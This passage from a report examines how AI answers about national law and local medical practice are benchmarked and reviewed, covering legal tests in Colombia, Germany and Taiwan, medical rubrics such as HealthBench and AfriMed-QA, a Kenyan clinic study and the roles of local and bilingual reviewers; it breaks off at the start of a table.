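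Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same multiple-choice questions about Taiwanese law, from 2024, in traditional Chinese, simplified Chinese and English. Its overall accuracy was similar in all three. In English, it did better on some statutes modelled on American ones, but worse on areas with specifically Taiwanese thresholds, such as tax.

Language made a much larger difference in the earlier test of Islamic law that Elmahjub and colleagues cite, where GPT-4o scored 46% in English and 28% in Arabic. So a developer can't assume that a model answers questions about a country's law equally well in every language. Translating all questions into English wouldn't solve the problem, since the Sydney tenants were already asking in English.

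### The Colombian benchmark

The most detailed recent test of language models on national law outside the main English-speaking markets comes from Colombia. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions in ten areas of law. Of these, 305 were multiple-choice, 682 required a short written answer, and 55 required a full analysis of a legal problem.

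On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy ranged from 0.577 for Command R to 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On written answers, GPT-5.4 had the best average score for correctness, at 0.45. Two AI judges compared each answer with an expert's reference answer. Three quarters of the score measured how well the factual claims matched and the rest measured similarity of meaning, so 0.45 does not mean that 45% of the answers were right.

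The factual part is an F-score, which falls when an answer omits points in the reference or adds points that are not in it, even if the added points are legally correct. Suppose the reference makes four points, and an answer includes two of them along with four other claims. Its F-score is (2 × 2) / (2 × 2 + 4 + 2) = 0.4. If its similarity of meaning is 0.6, the final score is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.45.

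A separate AI judge graded answers to 350 of the questions against a list of key points and rated only 8.8% of those answers useful to a practising lawyer. A Colombian legal expert, helped by two students who looked up the citations, graded a sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's scores and found 41.8% useful. The AI judge ranked the models in almost the same order as the expert team, with a correlation of 0.88, but its grades were much too low. Even by the team's standard, more than half of the answers from the 15 models combined were not useful, although the best models would have done better.

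The citation results matter most for reviewers. The judge checked 5,140 numbered citations to statutes, articles and rulings. It found that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% referred to a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% referred to something that did not exist. A reviewer who checked only whether the sources exist would catch about one in thirty of the bad citations.

Scores on this measure ranged from 90.3% correct for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for Nemotron 49B, so the average is a poor guide to the best systems. In its sample, the expert team confirmed the bad citations the judge had flagged and found others it had missed, so the true error rate may be somewhat higher.

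The models nearly always stayed on topic, but how directly an answer addressed the question had almost no relation to whether it was correct (a correlation of 0.08 across all 11,055 written answers). A reviewer without legal training who approves answers because they seem to the point would therefore learn almost nothing about whether they are right.

Taking the majority answer from several models doesn't work well either. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

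The project had few reviewers. Law students from the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and a legal assistant screened them. Three specialist evaluators covered all ten areas of law. Administrative and procedural law had two evaluators each, and most of the other areas had only one. Colombia has more than 50 million people, so the problem extends beyond very small jurisdictions.

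The reviewers and the assistant edited 93% of the approved questions at least once, but the project had no double coding, in which two experts judge the same item independently and compare results. If the only evaluator for tax law misremembered a rule, nobody else could catch the error, and the benchmark would mark correct answers as wrong. At least one faulty item got through, with an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Manrique and colleagues acknowledge that the project lacked double coding and recommend it for future versions.

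The models had no web access, which made the test harder than ordinary use. The lowest-scoring written question asked which judge wrote a particular Constitutional Court ruling from 2025. Four of the ten hardest questions asked for exact articles of a 2022 law on conciliation. A Colombian lawyer would look up these details, as would a chatbot with web search.

### Germany and Taiwan

German researchers had the resources for the double coding that Colombia's benchmark lacked. Nagl and colleagues tested 12 models on 596 exam-style cases and 531 shorter questions. Three reviewers graded each of 45 case solutions, some written by people and some by models, without knowing who had written it or what the other reviewers thought of it.

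The reviewers' highest and lowest grades for the same solution differed by an average of 23.9 points on a 100-point scale. The pass mark was 50, so a solution that deserved 55 could easily fail with one reviewer and pass with another. Disagreement like this is normal in grading German law. Nagl and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 examination answers, and the grades for a single answer spanned an average of 6.47 points on Germany's 18-point scale.

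Only one legal expert graded the answers in the Colombian study, so some of the gap between the expert's grades and the AI judge's may reflect that person's generosity. A second Colombian grader could have shown how much of the gap this explains.

The German project also used an AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini, for most of its grading. The judge's grades had a correlation of 0.76 with the human reviewers' average, and its pass/fail decisions agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.60. Its grade for a solution typically differed from their average by 10.8 points, which is small compared with the differences among the reviewers.

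Nagl and colleagues then applied a stricter test of whether the judge could replace a reviewer. For each of the five people who did the blind grading, they checked whether the judge agreed with the other reviewers about as well as that person did, with some allowance for its lower cost. To pass, it had to match at least half of them. It matched three of the five on solutions written by people but none on solutions written by models, where its correlation with the reviewers fell to 0.64. The other five AI judges they tried also did worse on model-written solutions.

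That is a serious weakness, because oversight mainly concerns model-written answers, though Nagl and colleagues point out that the sample is too small to settle the matter. The judge also had an expert-written reference solution for every case and grading criteria that followed German examination practice. Many countries would lack such material, and without lawyers to write it, the judge would have had much less guidance.

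Another way around the shortage of experts is to use work the state has already paid for, as *TW-LegalBench* does in Taiwan. The benchmark contains 16,493 multiple-choice questions with official answers from examinations held between 2020 and 2024, 117 essay questions with official scoring points, and 14,325 criminal judgments. Other countries that publish their professional examinations could build similar benchmarks without recruiting a large panel.

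Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on the multiple-choice questions, at 81.0%. On the essays, five models passed the threshold for becoming a lawyer, but none reached the one for judges and prosecutors. These passes are not quite comparable to human ones, because AI models graded the models' essays while people graded the human candidates' essays. The newest model tested dates from December 2025, so today's models may well do better.

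Chen and colleagues also gave the models the facts of 535 criminal cases and asked which provisions applied. The best model, a small one trained on Taiwanese material, matched the court's citations only 9.9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched them 5.7% of the time, and 24.1% of its citations were to provisions that don't exist, a much higher rate than in Colombia. The tasks were different, and the Taiwanese one required models to cite every provision from memory, down to the exact paragraph. But the difference in rates suggests that checking whether a provision exists, which a foreign lawyer or even a computer program can do, is far more useful for some tasks than for others.

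All four national and religious-law benchmarks relied on AI models to grade written answers, with varying amounts of expert work behind them.

| Benchmark | Who supplied the correct answers | Human check on the AI grading |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia (Manrique and colleagues) | Students and a legal team, with three evaluators | One expert and two students, 323 grades |
| Germany (Nagl and colleagues) | Authors of published examination cases, and the researchers | Five blind reviewers, 45 solutions |
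| Taiwan (Chen and colleagues) | State examiners | None reported |
| Islamic law (Elmahjub and colleagues) | One expert, from 38 texts | Two experts, 140 answers |

### Whether retrieving the law replaces local lawyers

Many of the errors above came from models that answered without looking up the law. A chatbot can instead search for the relevant statutes and judgments before it answers, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. If it retrieves the correct text, a developer might question the need to pay a local lawyer to check the answer.

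Retrieval would remove some of the review work. Seven of the ten hardest written questions in the Colombian benchmark required only a judge's name or an article number. A system with access to the official texts should get most of these right. Chen and colleagues also cite LawBench, a benchmark of Chinese law on which models generally did better when given the relevant statute.

The best-known measurements of complete retrieval systems come from a study of American legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues, published in 2025. Elmahjub and colleagues report its main results:

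| System | Accurate answers | Answers with false or unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI, with retrieval | 65% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, with retrieval | 42% | 33% |
| GPT-4, without retrieval | 49% | 43% |

Both research tools made fewer false claims than GPT-4 alone, but neither came close to eliminating them. These systems are now several generations old, and a current model with the same databases would probably do much better. But the tools had some of the best legal databases in the world. A tool for a country that publishes few of its judgments would have less to retrieve, however good the model.

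The Colombian study doesn't settle the question, because Manrique and colleagues excluded models with web access. They recommend basing answers on official sources but did not test whether this helps. A direct test would be to ask the same model the same Colombian questions with and without the official texts, then have local lawyers examine the errors that remain.

There are good reasons to expect some to remain. In the Veterans Affairs example, retrieval could easily return the 30-day rule, which is real and on topic, and miss the 60-day exception. Taranukhin and Shwartz conclude that somebody must still check each claim against both the authority the system found and the authority it left out. Amendments cause a further problem. Chen and colleagues cite LawShift, a test based on changes to China's criminal code, in which models tended to rely on the old law they learned in training.

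The German benchmark offers some indirect evidence. Participants who worked without AI, most of them law students, had two hours for each case and could use statutes, legal databases and the internet. The AI judge gave them an average of 50 points out of 100, and only 52% of their solutions passed. Access to the law did not make up for limited experience in applying it. The comparison with an AI model is loose, because a model reads faster and knows more than most students, but it must also recognise which of the texts it finds matter.

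Retrieval is therefore more likely to change local lawyers' work than to replace them. Software can confirm that a source exists and find the passage an answer relies on, and a foreign lawyer can often check whether the passage supports the claim. Local lawyers could then concentrate on missing exceptions, the standing of a ruling and how courts apply a rule. For the dismissed worker in Dar es Salaam, a search might easily find the thirty-day limit but miss the ruling on weekends.

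## Reviewing medical answers for local practice

A foreign doctor can more easily overlook local differences than a foreign lawyer, who expects the law to change at the border. Doctors learn much the same anatomy and pharmacology everywhere, so they may assume that advice that works at home will also work for a patient abroad.

### A child with a fever

Suppose a mother in a village in northern Nigeria tells a chatbot that her two-year-old has had a fever since last night. The chatbot advises her to keep him drinking, give paracetamol if he seems distressed, watch for danger signs such as a fit, and see a doctor if the fever lasts five days. A British doctor might well approve, because British parents get similar advice. But in northern Nigeria the fever could easily be malaria, which can kill a young child within days, so he needs a malaria test within about 24 hours.

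A British doctor who knew where the child lived would probably think of malaria, but the treatment is harder to check. Nigeria replaced chloroquine as its standard malaria drug in 2005 because the parasite had become resistant to it. Chloroquine still works in parts of Central America, so a doctor from Honduras could in good faith approve an answer recommending it. The reviewer also needs to know which drug the Nigerian guideline now recommends and whether the local clinic has it.

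"See a doctor" may be poor advice for a mother whose son has a fever. The nearest doctor could be a day's journey away, while a health worker in the next village has malaria tests. If she has to pay for transport, a test and medicine, the answer should make clear what to do first. The reviewer must also understand how she describes the illness. In Nigerian Pidgin, "body dey hot" means having a fever, and many Nigerians call any fever "malaria", so she may write that her son has malaria when he hasn't been tested.

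*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of African medical questions, gives other reasons why the right answer varies. A skin lesion looks different on dark skin. Some communities vaccinate children earlier or later, depending on when they can reach the children. African cancer patients typically seek care much later than patients in Western countries, which changes what a clinician should do at the first visit.

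### Turning physicians' judgment into a score

OpenAI's HealthBench turns physicians' views of a good answer into rubrics, in which harmful content carries negative points. A grader decides only whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is:

score = points for all the criteria met / total of the positive points

In the invented example below, a Nigerian and a British physician each write a rubric for the question about the fever.

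| Criterion | Nigerian rubric | British rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Advises a malaria test within a day | +10 | not included |
| Lists danger signs that need urgent care | +6 | +6 |
| Recommends fluids, and paracetamol for distress | +4 | +4 |
| Says to see a doctor if the fever lasts five days | −8 | +5 |

The chatbot's answer meets the last three criteria. It scores 15/15, or 100%, on the British rubric and (6 + 4 − 8)/20, or 10%, on the Nigerian one.

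Even physicians using the same rubric often disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 members of OpenAI's panel. Usually two physicians judged whether an answer met a given criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, comes to only about 0.36. This figure is approximate because some cases had more than two graders.

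On OpenAI's own measure, physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time. The grades from GPT-4.1, which grades HealthBench, matched theirs about as well. The model can therefore replace a physician on the panel, but it can't supply local knowledge that the rubric lacks. The judgments also cover only 34 shared criteria, so they don't show how well physicians would agree on criteria written for a single conversation, where most local details would appear.

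Removing unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement, because differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgments. The criterion explained another 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. When a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement more than doubled. Genuine medical uncertainty had no such effect. Stating the country and type of clinic in each question might therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, since missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

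### Guidelines as an answer key

One alternative is to take the correct answers from clinical guidelines. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes Kenyan researchers' argument that HealthBench relied too much on expert opinion, neglected tropical diseases and made Western assumptions about care. The researchers proposed a test based on guidelines but did not run one. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark that generates its criteria from guidelines, adds that HealthBench gives no clear reason for weighting one criterion above another.

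Guidelines seem to support most of OpenAI's criteria, at least in HealthBench Professional, the later version for clinicians. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) reports that an AI model checked HealthBench Professional's 985 clinical criteria, with some manual verification. Guidelines supported 881 (89%) and contradicted 28. But a criterion that matches one country's guideline can contradict another's.

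To make such conflicts visible, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links each medical criterion to a record of its source, including, where applicable, the issuer, year, version and region. A Nigerian reviewer could then see that a criterion came from a British guideline.

Researchers in Brazil built a test, HealthBench-BR, from all 178 national guidelines available from the health ministry in March 2026 (Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*). Managers in the public health system, which serves more than 200 million people, must follow these guidelines. Despite its name, the test is not an adaptation of HealthBench. GPT-5.2 wrote five true and five false statements in Portuguese for each guideline, making the false ones by changing a detail such as a dose or the interval between check-ups. The researchers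 do not report that any clinician checked these 1,780 statements.

The test revealed a gap that earlier Brazilian benchmarks, which used examinations and patients' questions, had not measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general-purpose model, correctly judged 79.3% of the statements from the half of the guidelines set aside for testing. Since guessing would score 50%, a model that knew 59% of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to score about the same.

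A much smaller model scored 59.4% by itself but 90.0% when a search tool gave it passages from the guidelines. Searching the open web was less effective. Google's AI Overview, the summary shown above search results, scored 70.5% on the statements it answered. It also called 69.6% of statements true when only half were, so someone who asks Google to confirm a wrong dose may be told it is right.

As with law, retrieving the right documents can correct many errors but doesn't remove the need for local experts. If GPT-5.2 misread a guideline, the answer key is wrong, and a clinician would be most likely to notice. A guideline also can't show whether a pharmacy in a small Amazonian town has the recommended drug. Abonizio and colleagues acknowledge that they tested recall of guidelines rather than real consultations.

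### Questions from local clinicians and patients

*AfriMed-QA* instead began with local people. Its 621 contributors, from 16 countries, produced 15,275 questions, all in English. The project recruited professors from medical schools in five countries, along with other clinicians and trainees. It told those writing professional questions to use African sources and avoid material for American examinations. By contrast, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2025), who work in Switzerland, took the patient cases in *HIVMedQA* from the US licensing examination, although most people with HIV live in Africa. They validated their questions with one infectious disease physician.

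For *AfriMed-QA*, 58 clinicians judged whether answers were correct, potentially harmful or incomplete. Another 321 people without clinical training judged whether answers to patients' questions were relevant, helpful and suited to the local context. This second group rated the models' answers above those written by clinicians, which were shorter and left more out. The project did not let the group judge correctness, so its ratings are not evidence that the models gave better medical advice.

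GPT-4o did best on the experts' multiple-choice questions, answering 79% correctly, about nine points below its score on American examination questions. The American questions had been public for years, so models may have seen some of them in training, which would exaggerate the gap. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

The pattern across specialties may be more lasting. Models did better in fields such as rheumatology and kidney medicine than in surgery, paediatrics, infectious diseases and obstetrics. A high overall score could therefore hide weaknesses in the fields that matter most in poorer countries.

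Models also did relatively well on questions that mentioned African places. Olatunji and colleagues point out that trainees wrote most of these, while professors wrote many of the harder ones. Still, the result suggests that changing an American patient's location to Uganda is not enough to localise a test. More than 60% of the experts' multiple-choice questions in *AfriMed-QA* came from West Africa, which limits its geographical coverage.

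Questions written by clinicians can still differ from those patients ask. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes Samiksha, a health benchmark in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Five Indian civil-society organisations with health care experience advised on topics and on what makes a good answer. Fifteen native speakers then wrote 810 questions, and 23 native speakers, including 12 of the question writers, rated three models' answers. All the writers and raters were paid data workers, and the project did not use clinicians to grade the answers.

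The questions show how family and custom affect medical decisions. One person had heard from older women at home that a baby should breastfeed immediately after birth, but doctors at the hospital prevented it. WHO recommends starting within an hour, so a model that automatically sided with the doctors could give bad advice. Another person disliked taking tablets for diabetes and wanted to control it without them. A useful answer has to address that reluctance as well as explain the treatment.

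Hamna and colleagues also had the workers adapt questions from an existing chatbot's records. One question, in English, was "how to take the shadow pill". This is almost certainly Chhaya, a contraceptive supplied by India's public health system, whose name means "shadow" in Hindi. Women take it twice a week for three months and once a week after that. A foreign doctor who didn't recognise the name might approve an answer telling a woman to take one every day, as with most contraceptive pills. A nurse at an Indian family planning clinic would be much more likely to spot the mistake. The data workers found such questions hard to adapt because they lacked medical knowledge.

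They similarly found it hard to judge the accuracy of answers, even though the project asked only for their general impression. They felt confident rating clarity, relevance and conciseness. Their ratings correlated at just 0.13 with those of AI judges. Neither set of accuracy ratings is reliable enough to show which was right.

### Local data in training

Clinicians can also affect a model's quality by preparing the material it learns from. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at HelpMum, a Nigerian health organisation, trained two versions of a small Meta model. One answered questions about pregnancy and newborn care, and the other about vaccination. They tested each version on 100 questions that other AI models wrote to reflect common enquiries in African health care.

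Two Nigerian physicians, who both work at HelpMum and co-authored the study, rated the answers from 1 to 5 and flagged serious problems. They did not know whether each answer came from the original model or the retrained one. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.82.

| | Pregnancy and newborn care | Vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | more than 36,000 | more than 9,000 |
| Share prepared by clinicians | about 32% | none |
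| Average rating, original → retrained | 4.07 → 4.27 | 4.25 → 4.03 |
| Serious problems, original → retrained | 14 → 7 | 13 → 38 |

The physicians' comments show why local experience matters. One noted that the original model had recommended ultrasound scans more often than rural clinics could manage. The retrained vaccination model gave poor advice about keeping vaccines cold. It also understated how a power cut limits the time a clinic has to use a vaccine after mixing it with liquid. A doctor who has always worked with reliable electricity could miss that error.

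GPT-4o produced about 89% of the vaccination examples by turning web pages from respected bodies such as WHO and UNICEF into questions and answers, so good sources did not guarantee good training data. Ajibade and colleagues think the lack of clinician-prepared material contributed to the poor result, but the study can't isolate its effect because the vaccination set was also much smaller and the subject may be harder.

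The physicians had no significant overall preference between the two vaccination models, even though they had flagged almost three times as many problems in the retrained one. If the developer had relied on preferences alone, as is often done in preference training, it might not have discovered that retraining had made the model more dangerous.

### Medical tests translated into Swahili and Yoruba

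Many researchers test medical knowledge in African languages by translating existing questions. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* used AI models to translate 11 medical datasets, creating GlobMed, a collection of more than 800,000 entries in 20 languages. The paper tested 56 models in 12 of these languages, and nearly all did markedly worse in Swahili, Yoruba, Wolof and Zulu than in the language of the original questions.

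Those results show that language affects performance, but they don't measure whether answers suit local practice. Many of the questions come from American or Spanish examinations, and translating them does not change which answer is marked correct. A model could score well in Yoruba and still give a Nigerian patient advice meant for someone in the United States.

The GlobMed researchers say that differences between languages persisted in their 30-case HealthBench test, but the test can't confirm this gap because GPT-5.5 graded the English answers while pairs of medical experts graded the answers in the other languages. The same bilingual experts should have graded both the English and Yoruba answers, or GPT-5.5 should have graded the answers in all six languages alongside the experts.

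A separate check of the translations shows that even two qualified reviewers can often disagree. For each of six languages, two experts rated 300 translated samples from 1 to 5. The researchers counted two ratings as agreeing if both were low (1 or 2), both were 3, or both were high (4 or 5). The Yoruba experts agreed on the accuracy of only 53% of samples, compared with 100% for Swahili.

The Swahili agreement figure is less impressive than it looks. The average accuracy rating was 4.41, so if both experts gave nearly everything a 4 or 5, they would have agreed almost automatically. The Yoruba average was 3.74, which left more room for disagreement. Either the Yoruba translations included more borderline cases or the Yoruba experts had different standards. A third Yoruba expert could have helped settle the disputed samples.

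### Reviewing AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Tests of written answers can't show whether AI advice improves care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of such advice at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who complete three years of academic training and a one-year internship. AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o, checked clinicians' notes during each visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians had to read the advice in a red warning before continuing, but they made the final decision.

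Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, and the study compared the two groups over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians checked visit records for errors without seeing patients' identities.

| | Reduction in errors with the tool |
|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% |

The study also reports that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14. Combined with the percentages, these figures imply that clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in roughly a third of visits and treatment errors in more than half. Many serious problems remained even with the tool.

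Patients' own reports showed less benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most people recover from minor illnesses anyway, so this measure might miss a real improvement. But the physicians saw only the written records, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. That is especially plausible for history-taking, where a warning might prompt a clinician to write down something the patient had already said. Several of the study's authors work for Penda or OpenAI, so the graders' independence is especially important.

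The measured reduction in errors was larger when GPT-4.1 reviewed the visits than when physicians did. Treatment errors fell by 22% in GPT-4.1's ratings and 13% in the physicians', and diagnostic errors fell by 19% and 16%.

Penda's staff did much of the local review before the study began. They adapted the tool to Kenyan guidelines, local diseases and the clinics' own procedures. In testing, it gave too many red warnings about gaps in patients' histories. The missing questions were reasonable, but asking them all would have changed how the clinics worked too much, so Penda relaxed the standard. It kept red warnings for missing vital signs such as temperature. An outside physician could have identified the missing questions, but Penda's staff knew which ones a busy clinic could add.

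### Nurses, clinical officers and community health workers

Where doctors are scarce, other health workers could review some of the answers. Ajibade and colleagues suggest adding midwives and community health workers to panels like theirs. These workers often know more than a hospital doctor about what a village clinic stocks, how patients describe an illness and whether a family can afford to travel.

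A sensible division of work would follow what each group does every day:

| Reviewer | What they could check |
|---|---|
| Community health worker | Whether people will understand the advice and can follow it, what it will cost them, and where they should go first |
| Nurse or midwife | Routine pregnancy care, breastfeeding, wound care, and vaccine schedules and storage |
| Clinical officer | Common infections and injuries, first-choice drugs and doses, and when to refer a patient |
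| Doctor | Complicated pregnancies, rare diseases, patients with several conditions, and cases the guidelines don't cover |

For the Nigerian child with a fever, a community health worker with malaria training could reject the advice to wait five days. If the child also had sickle cell disease and took other medicines, a doctor should check the answer.

The Kenyan evidence is a reason to be cautious about using clinical officers without support. The physicians found many errors in clinical officers' work, and the officers may overlook the same errors in an AI answer. They may also reject good advice. Before the main study, Penda tried a version of its tool that gave feedback only when clinicians asked for it. Staff who reviewed its use found many cases in which clinicians had not followed correct and useful advice. Some clinicians may have disagreed with the advice, but others may have been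 too busy to follow it.

Doctors make mistakes too, and Korom and colleagues cite research showing that health workers at several levels of Kenya's system often depart from national guidelines. Giving every reviewer the relevant guideline would help. Before Penda used AI, it added reminders based on guidelines to its electronic records, and within a year adherence rose from the national level of 40% to more than 90%, though other improvements at the clinics probably contributed.

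Community health workers also can't always represent patients' preferences. The organisations that advised Samiksha said these workers tended to prefer concise answers, while patients and their carers wanted longer, more reassuring ones. So a panel of only health workers might favour answers that leave patients uncertain or worried.

None of these studies reports how nurses' or clinical officers' grades compare with doctors' on the same AI answers. A developer could find out by having both groups independently grade a few hundred answers using the guideline, and asking a senior local doctor to settle disagreements. It should report the results by question type and count the dangerous answers each group approved. If nurses caught nearly all the dangerous advice about breastfeeding but missed much of it about drug interactions, the developer would know which questions still needed a doctor.

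## Translators and bilingual generalists as reviewers

A developer who can't find enough nurses or lawyers may turn to people who simply know both languages, such as professional translators. They can check some parts of an answer well, but other parts need a local expert.

### Four layers of an answer

Suppose a man in Bogotá asks a chatbot, in Spanish, what to do because his health insurer won't pay for a drug. The chatbot tells him to file a *tutela*, an action that lets anyone in Colombia ask a judge to protect a fundamental right without hiring a lawyer. It adds that the judge must decide within ten days. A reviewer has four layers to check:

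| Layer | What the reviewer asks | Who can usually answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Is the Spanish clear and natural? | A literate native speaker |
| Meaning | Does a translation say the same as the original? | A translator |
| Institutional fit | Do the procedures, services and products exist where he lives? | A local resident for everyday matters, otherwise a professional |
| Professional correctness | Is this the right advice for his case? | A Colombian lawyer |

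English law has no equivalent of the Colombian tutela. A translator might choose "injunction", which suggests an expensive case with lawyers, and a translator from Spain might first think of guardianship, a common legal meaning of the word there. An experienced legal translator would keep the Spanish word and explain it. She still couldn't tell a man in a dispute with his insurer whether to file a tutela, because it is generally available only when he has no other effective remedy, and that depends on how Colombian courts treat such disputes.

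Standards for judging translations tend to cover only wording and meaning. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, sorts errors into those of accuracy and those of fluency or style. By that standard, a faithful translation has no errors even if the advice in it is wrong for Colombia.

Replacing foreign product names with local ones can make a rubric wrong. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) describes a HealthBench conversation in Italian about a cough syrup, with a rubric that refers to the syrup's ingredients. If a translator replaced the syrup's name with that of a Japanese one and left the rest of the rubric unchanged, the rubric would penalise a true statement about the Japanese syrup's ingredients, because its formula is different.

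### The same answers under two rubrics

In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, the Japanese researchers Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of HealthBench would work in Japan after translation. They had an AI model sort all 5,000 conversations and their grading criteria. The model classified 82% of the conversations as usable unchanged, but the criteria for only 39% of them. Although these classifications came from a model rather than physicians, they suggest that patients' questions differ less between countries than the standards for a good answer do.

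JHealthBench-L brought in physicians to localise 79 consultations with patients and other members of the public. The project had four stages:

1. GPT-5.5 translated the conversations and criteria into Japanese. This plain translation became the baseline.
2. The same model, now with web search, drafted a version for Japan and cited sources such as government agencies, medical societies and package inserts. It could not change the number of points for any criterion.
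3. A specialist compared the original, the translation and the draft. For each criterion, the specialist kept the translation, accepted the draft, rewrote the text or deleted it, and could also change the points.
4. Two other physicians reviewed every criterion without knowing where its text came from. A group centred on the project's physician co-authors settled the remaining questions.

Some of the changes needed no medical knowledge, such as giving the ambulance number as 119, which any adult in Japan knows. But the project also replaced enoxaparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, with a different form of heparin for patients who have to stop taking warfarin temporarily. A translator would have no reason to make that change, because the name "enoxaparin" is easy to translate.

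The researchers then collected answers from 18 models and graded them under both the translated and the localised rubrics. They used a model judge whose verdicts matched those the physicians had settled on with a kappa of 0.70. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.424 to 0.451, and the ranking of the models barely moved. Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, was 0.817:

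tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Eighteen models make 153 pairs, so 139 pairs kept their order and 14 reversed: (139 − 14) / 153 ≈ 0.817.

The verdicts on individual criteria changed much more. In 44 cases the conversation was identical in both versions, so the researchers could grade the same answers twice.

| Criteria | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
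| Same text and points in both versions | 7.3% |
| Modified text | 17.7% |
| Modified text, adapted to Japan | 25.5% |
| Changed points | 51.8% |

The 7.3% is noise, since the judge sometimes gives a different verdict when it grades the same criterion again. After allowing for this noise, about one in ten verdicts on the modified criteria flipped because the criterion had changed. Some of the changes to the criteria fixed faults in the original rubrics rather than adapting them to Japan.

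One case shows how a ranking can stay stable while many verdicts are wrong. In a conversation translated from Brazilian Portuguese into Japanese, a user asks about acute chest pain. Claude Opus 5.5 tells the user to call 119 and not to drive. The translated rubric gives nine points for telling the user to call an ambulance, but only if the answer includes Brazil's emergency numbers. Each of the 18 models answered three times, and none of the 54 answers earned those points. Under the localised rubric, 48 did, and the Claude answer's score rose from 0.51 to 0.84. The mistake could not affect the models' order because every model had lost the same nine points.

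Flips can also cancel each other out. Across the 44 cases with identical conversations, average scores rose by only 0.018, so losses elsewhere must have offset many of the gains.

A translated test may therefore be good enough for choosing between models, at least when their performance differs widely. It is less reliable for deciding whether a model's answers are safe to give to patients. Using it in training could do real damage, because a model rewarded under the translated rubric would learn to give people in Japan a Brazilian phone number.

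The translated version also understated some differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.078 higher after localisation, while Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, showed no clear change. A foreign rubric gives models little credit for knowing more about Japan.

### How much of the work needed physicians

Specialists accepted the model's version for 80.7% of the criteria, kept the plain translation for 14.5%, and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. There are several reasons to doubt that a bilingual generalist with a good AI model could do nearly all the work, though these figures might suggest it.

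The specialists had to read every criterion to find the ones that needed rewriting. They or later reviewers rewrote or amended the text of 116 of the 1,022 criteria (11%) in the finished benchmark. Physicians may also have accepted some drafts that they would have written differently. The project measured how often they accepted a draft, not how often it was the best available version.

The model was good at replacing names, but it tended to add detail, and its edited criteria were typically 15% longer than the translations. Physicians did most of the cutting, splitting and reweighting. They also caught five criteria that included a Japanese term but still contained foreign assumptions. In one type of error, the model had named a Japanese institution that doesn't provide the service in question. A translator could easily approve this because the name itself is correct.

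Physicians flagged 67 items in the final review. Hisada and colleagues attribute only about five of them to translation, about 18 to the model's localisation draft, and roughly a third to HealthBench itself. One original HealthBench criterion deducted eight points for telling a user what to do when the ambulance arrives, even though that is good advice. Another was incomplete and read only "Uses heavily technical terms like."

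A careful generalist could notice both of those faults but might not be able to fix others. In a conversation about postnatal depression, an answer could earn seven points for suggesting that the user split or skip doses of an antidepressant, and lose ten for recommending this without telling her to consult her psychiatrist. Anyone reading closely could see the conflict, and GPT-5.5 flagged it. Physicians resolved it by deducting ten points for the suggestion, because a patient who stops an antidepressant on her own risks withdrawal symptoms and relapse.

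The project budgeted an hour of physicians' time per case, or about 80 hours in all, and paid them roughly 860,000 yen. At an hour per case, the 420 hours estimated earlier for Malawi's obstetricians would be enough to localise about 420 consultations. However, the Japanese drafts relied on guidelines and package inserts that the model could find online. Fewer such sources exist for Malawi, so the model's drafts would probably be worse and physicians would have more to rewrite. The 79 cases are also not a random sample of HealthBench, so the percentages may not hold for other specialties or countries.

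### Errors in translated tests

Many tests in smaller languages have problems with wording and meaning, which bilingual people are well placed to find. The test set for four African languages that Marivate mentions is part of FLORES, a collection of Wikipedia sentences translated into more than 200 languages. Developers use it to test machine translation. For *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024) had volunteer native speakers check about 1,000 sentences in each of its two public parts.

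| Language | Sentences corrected, development part | Sentences corrected, test part |
|---|---|---|
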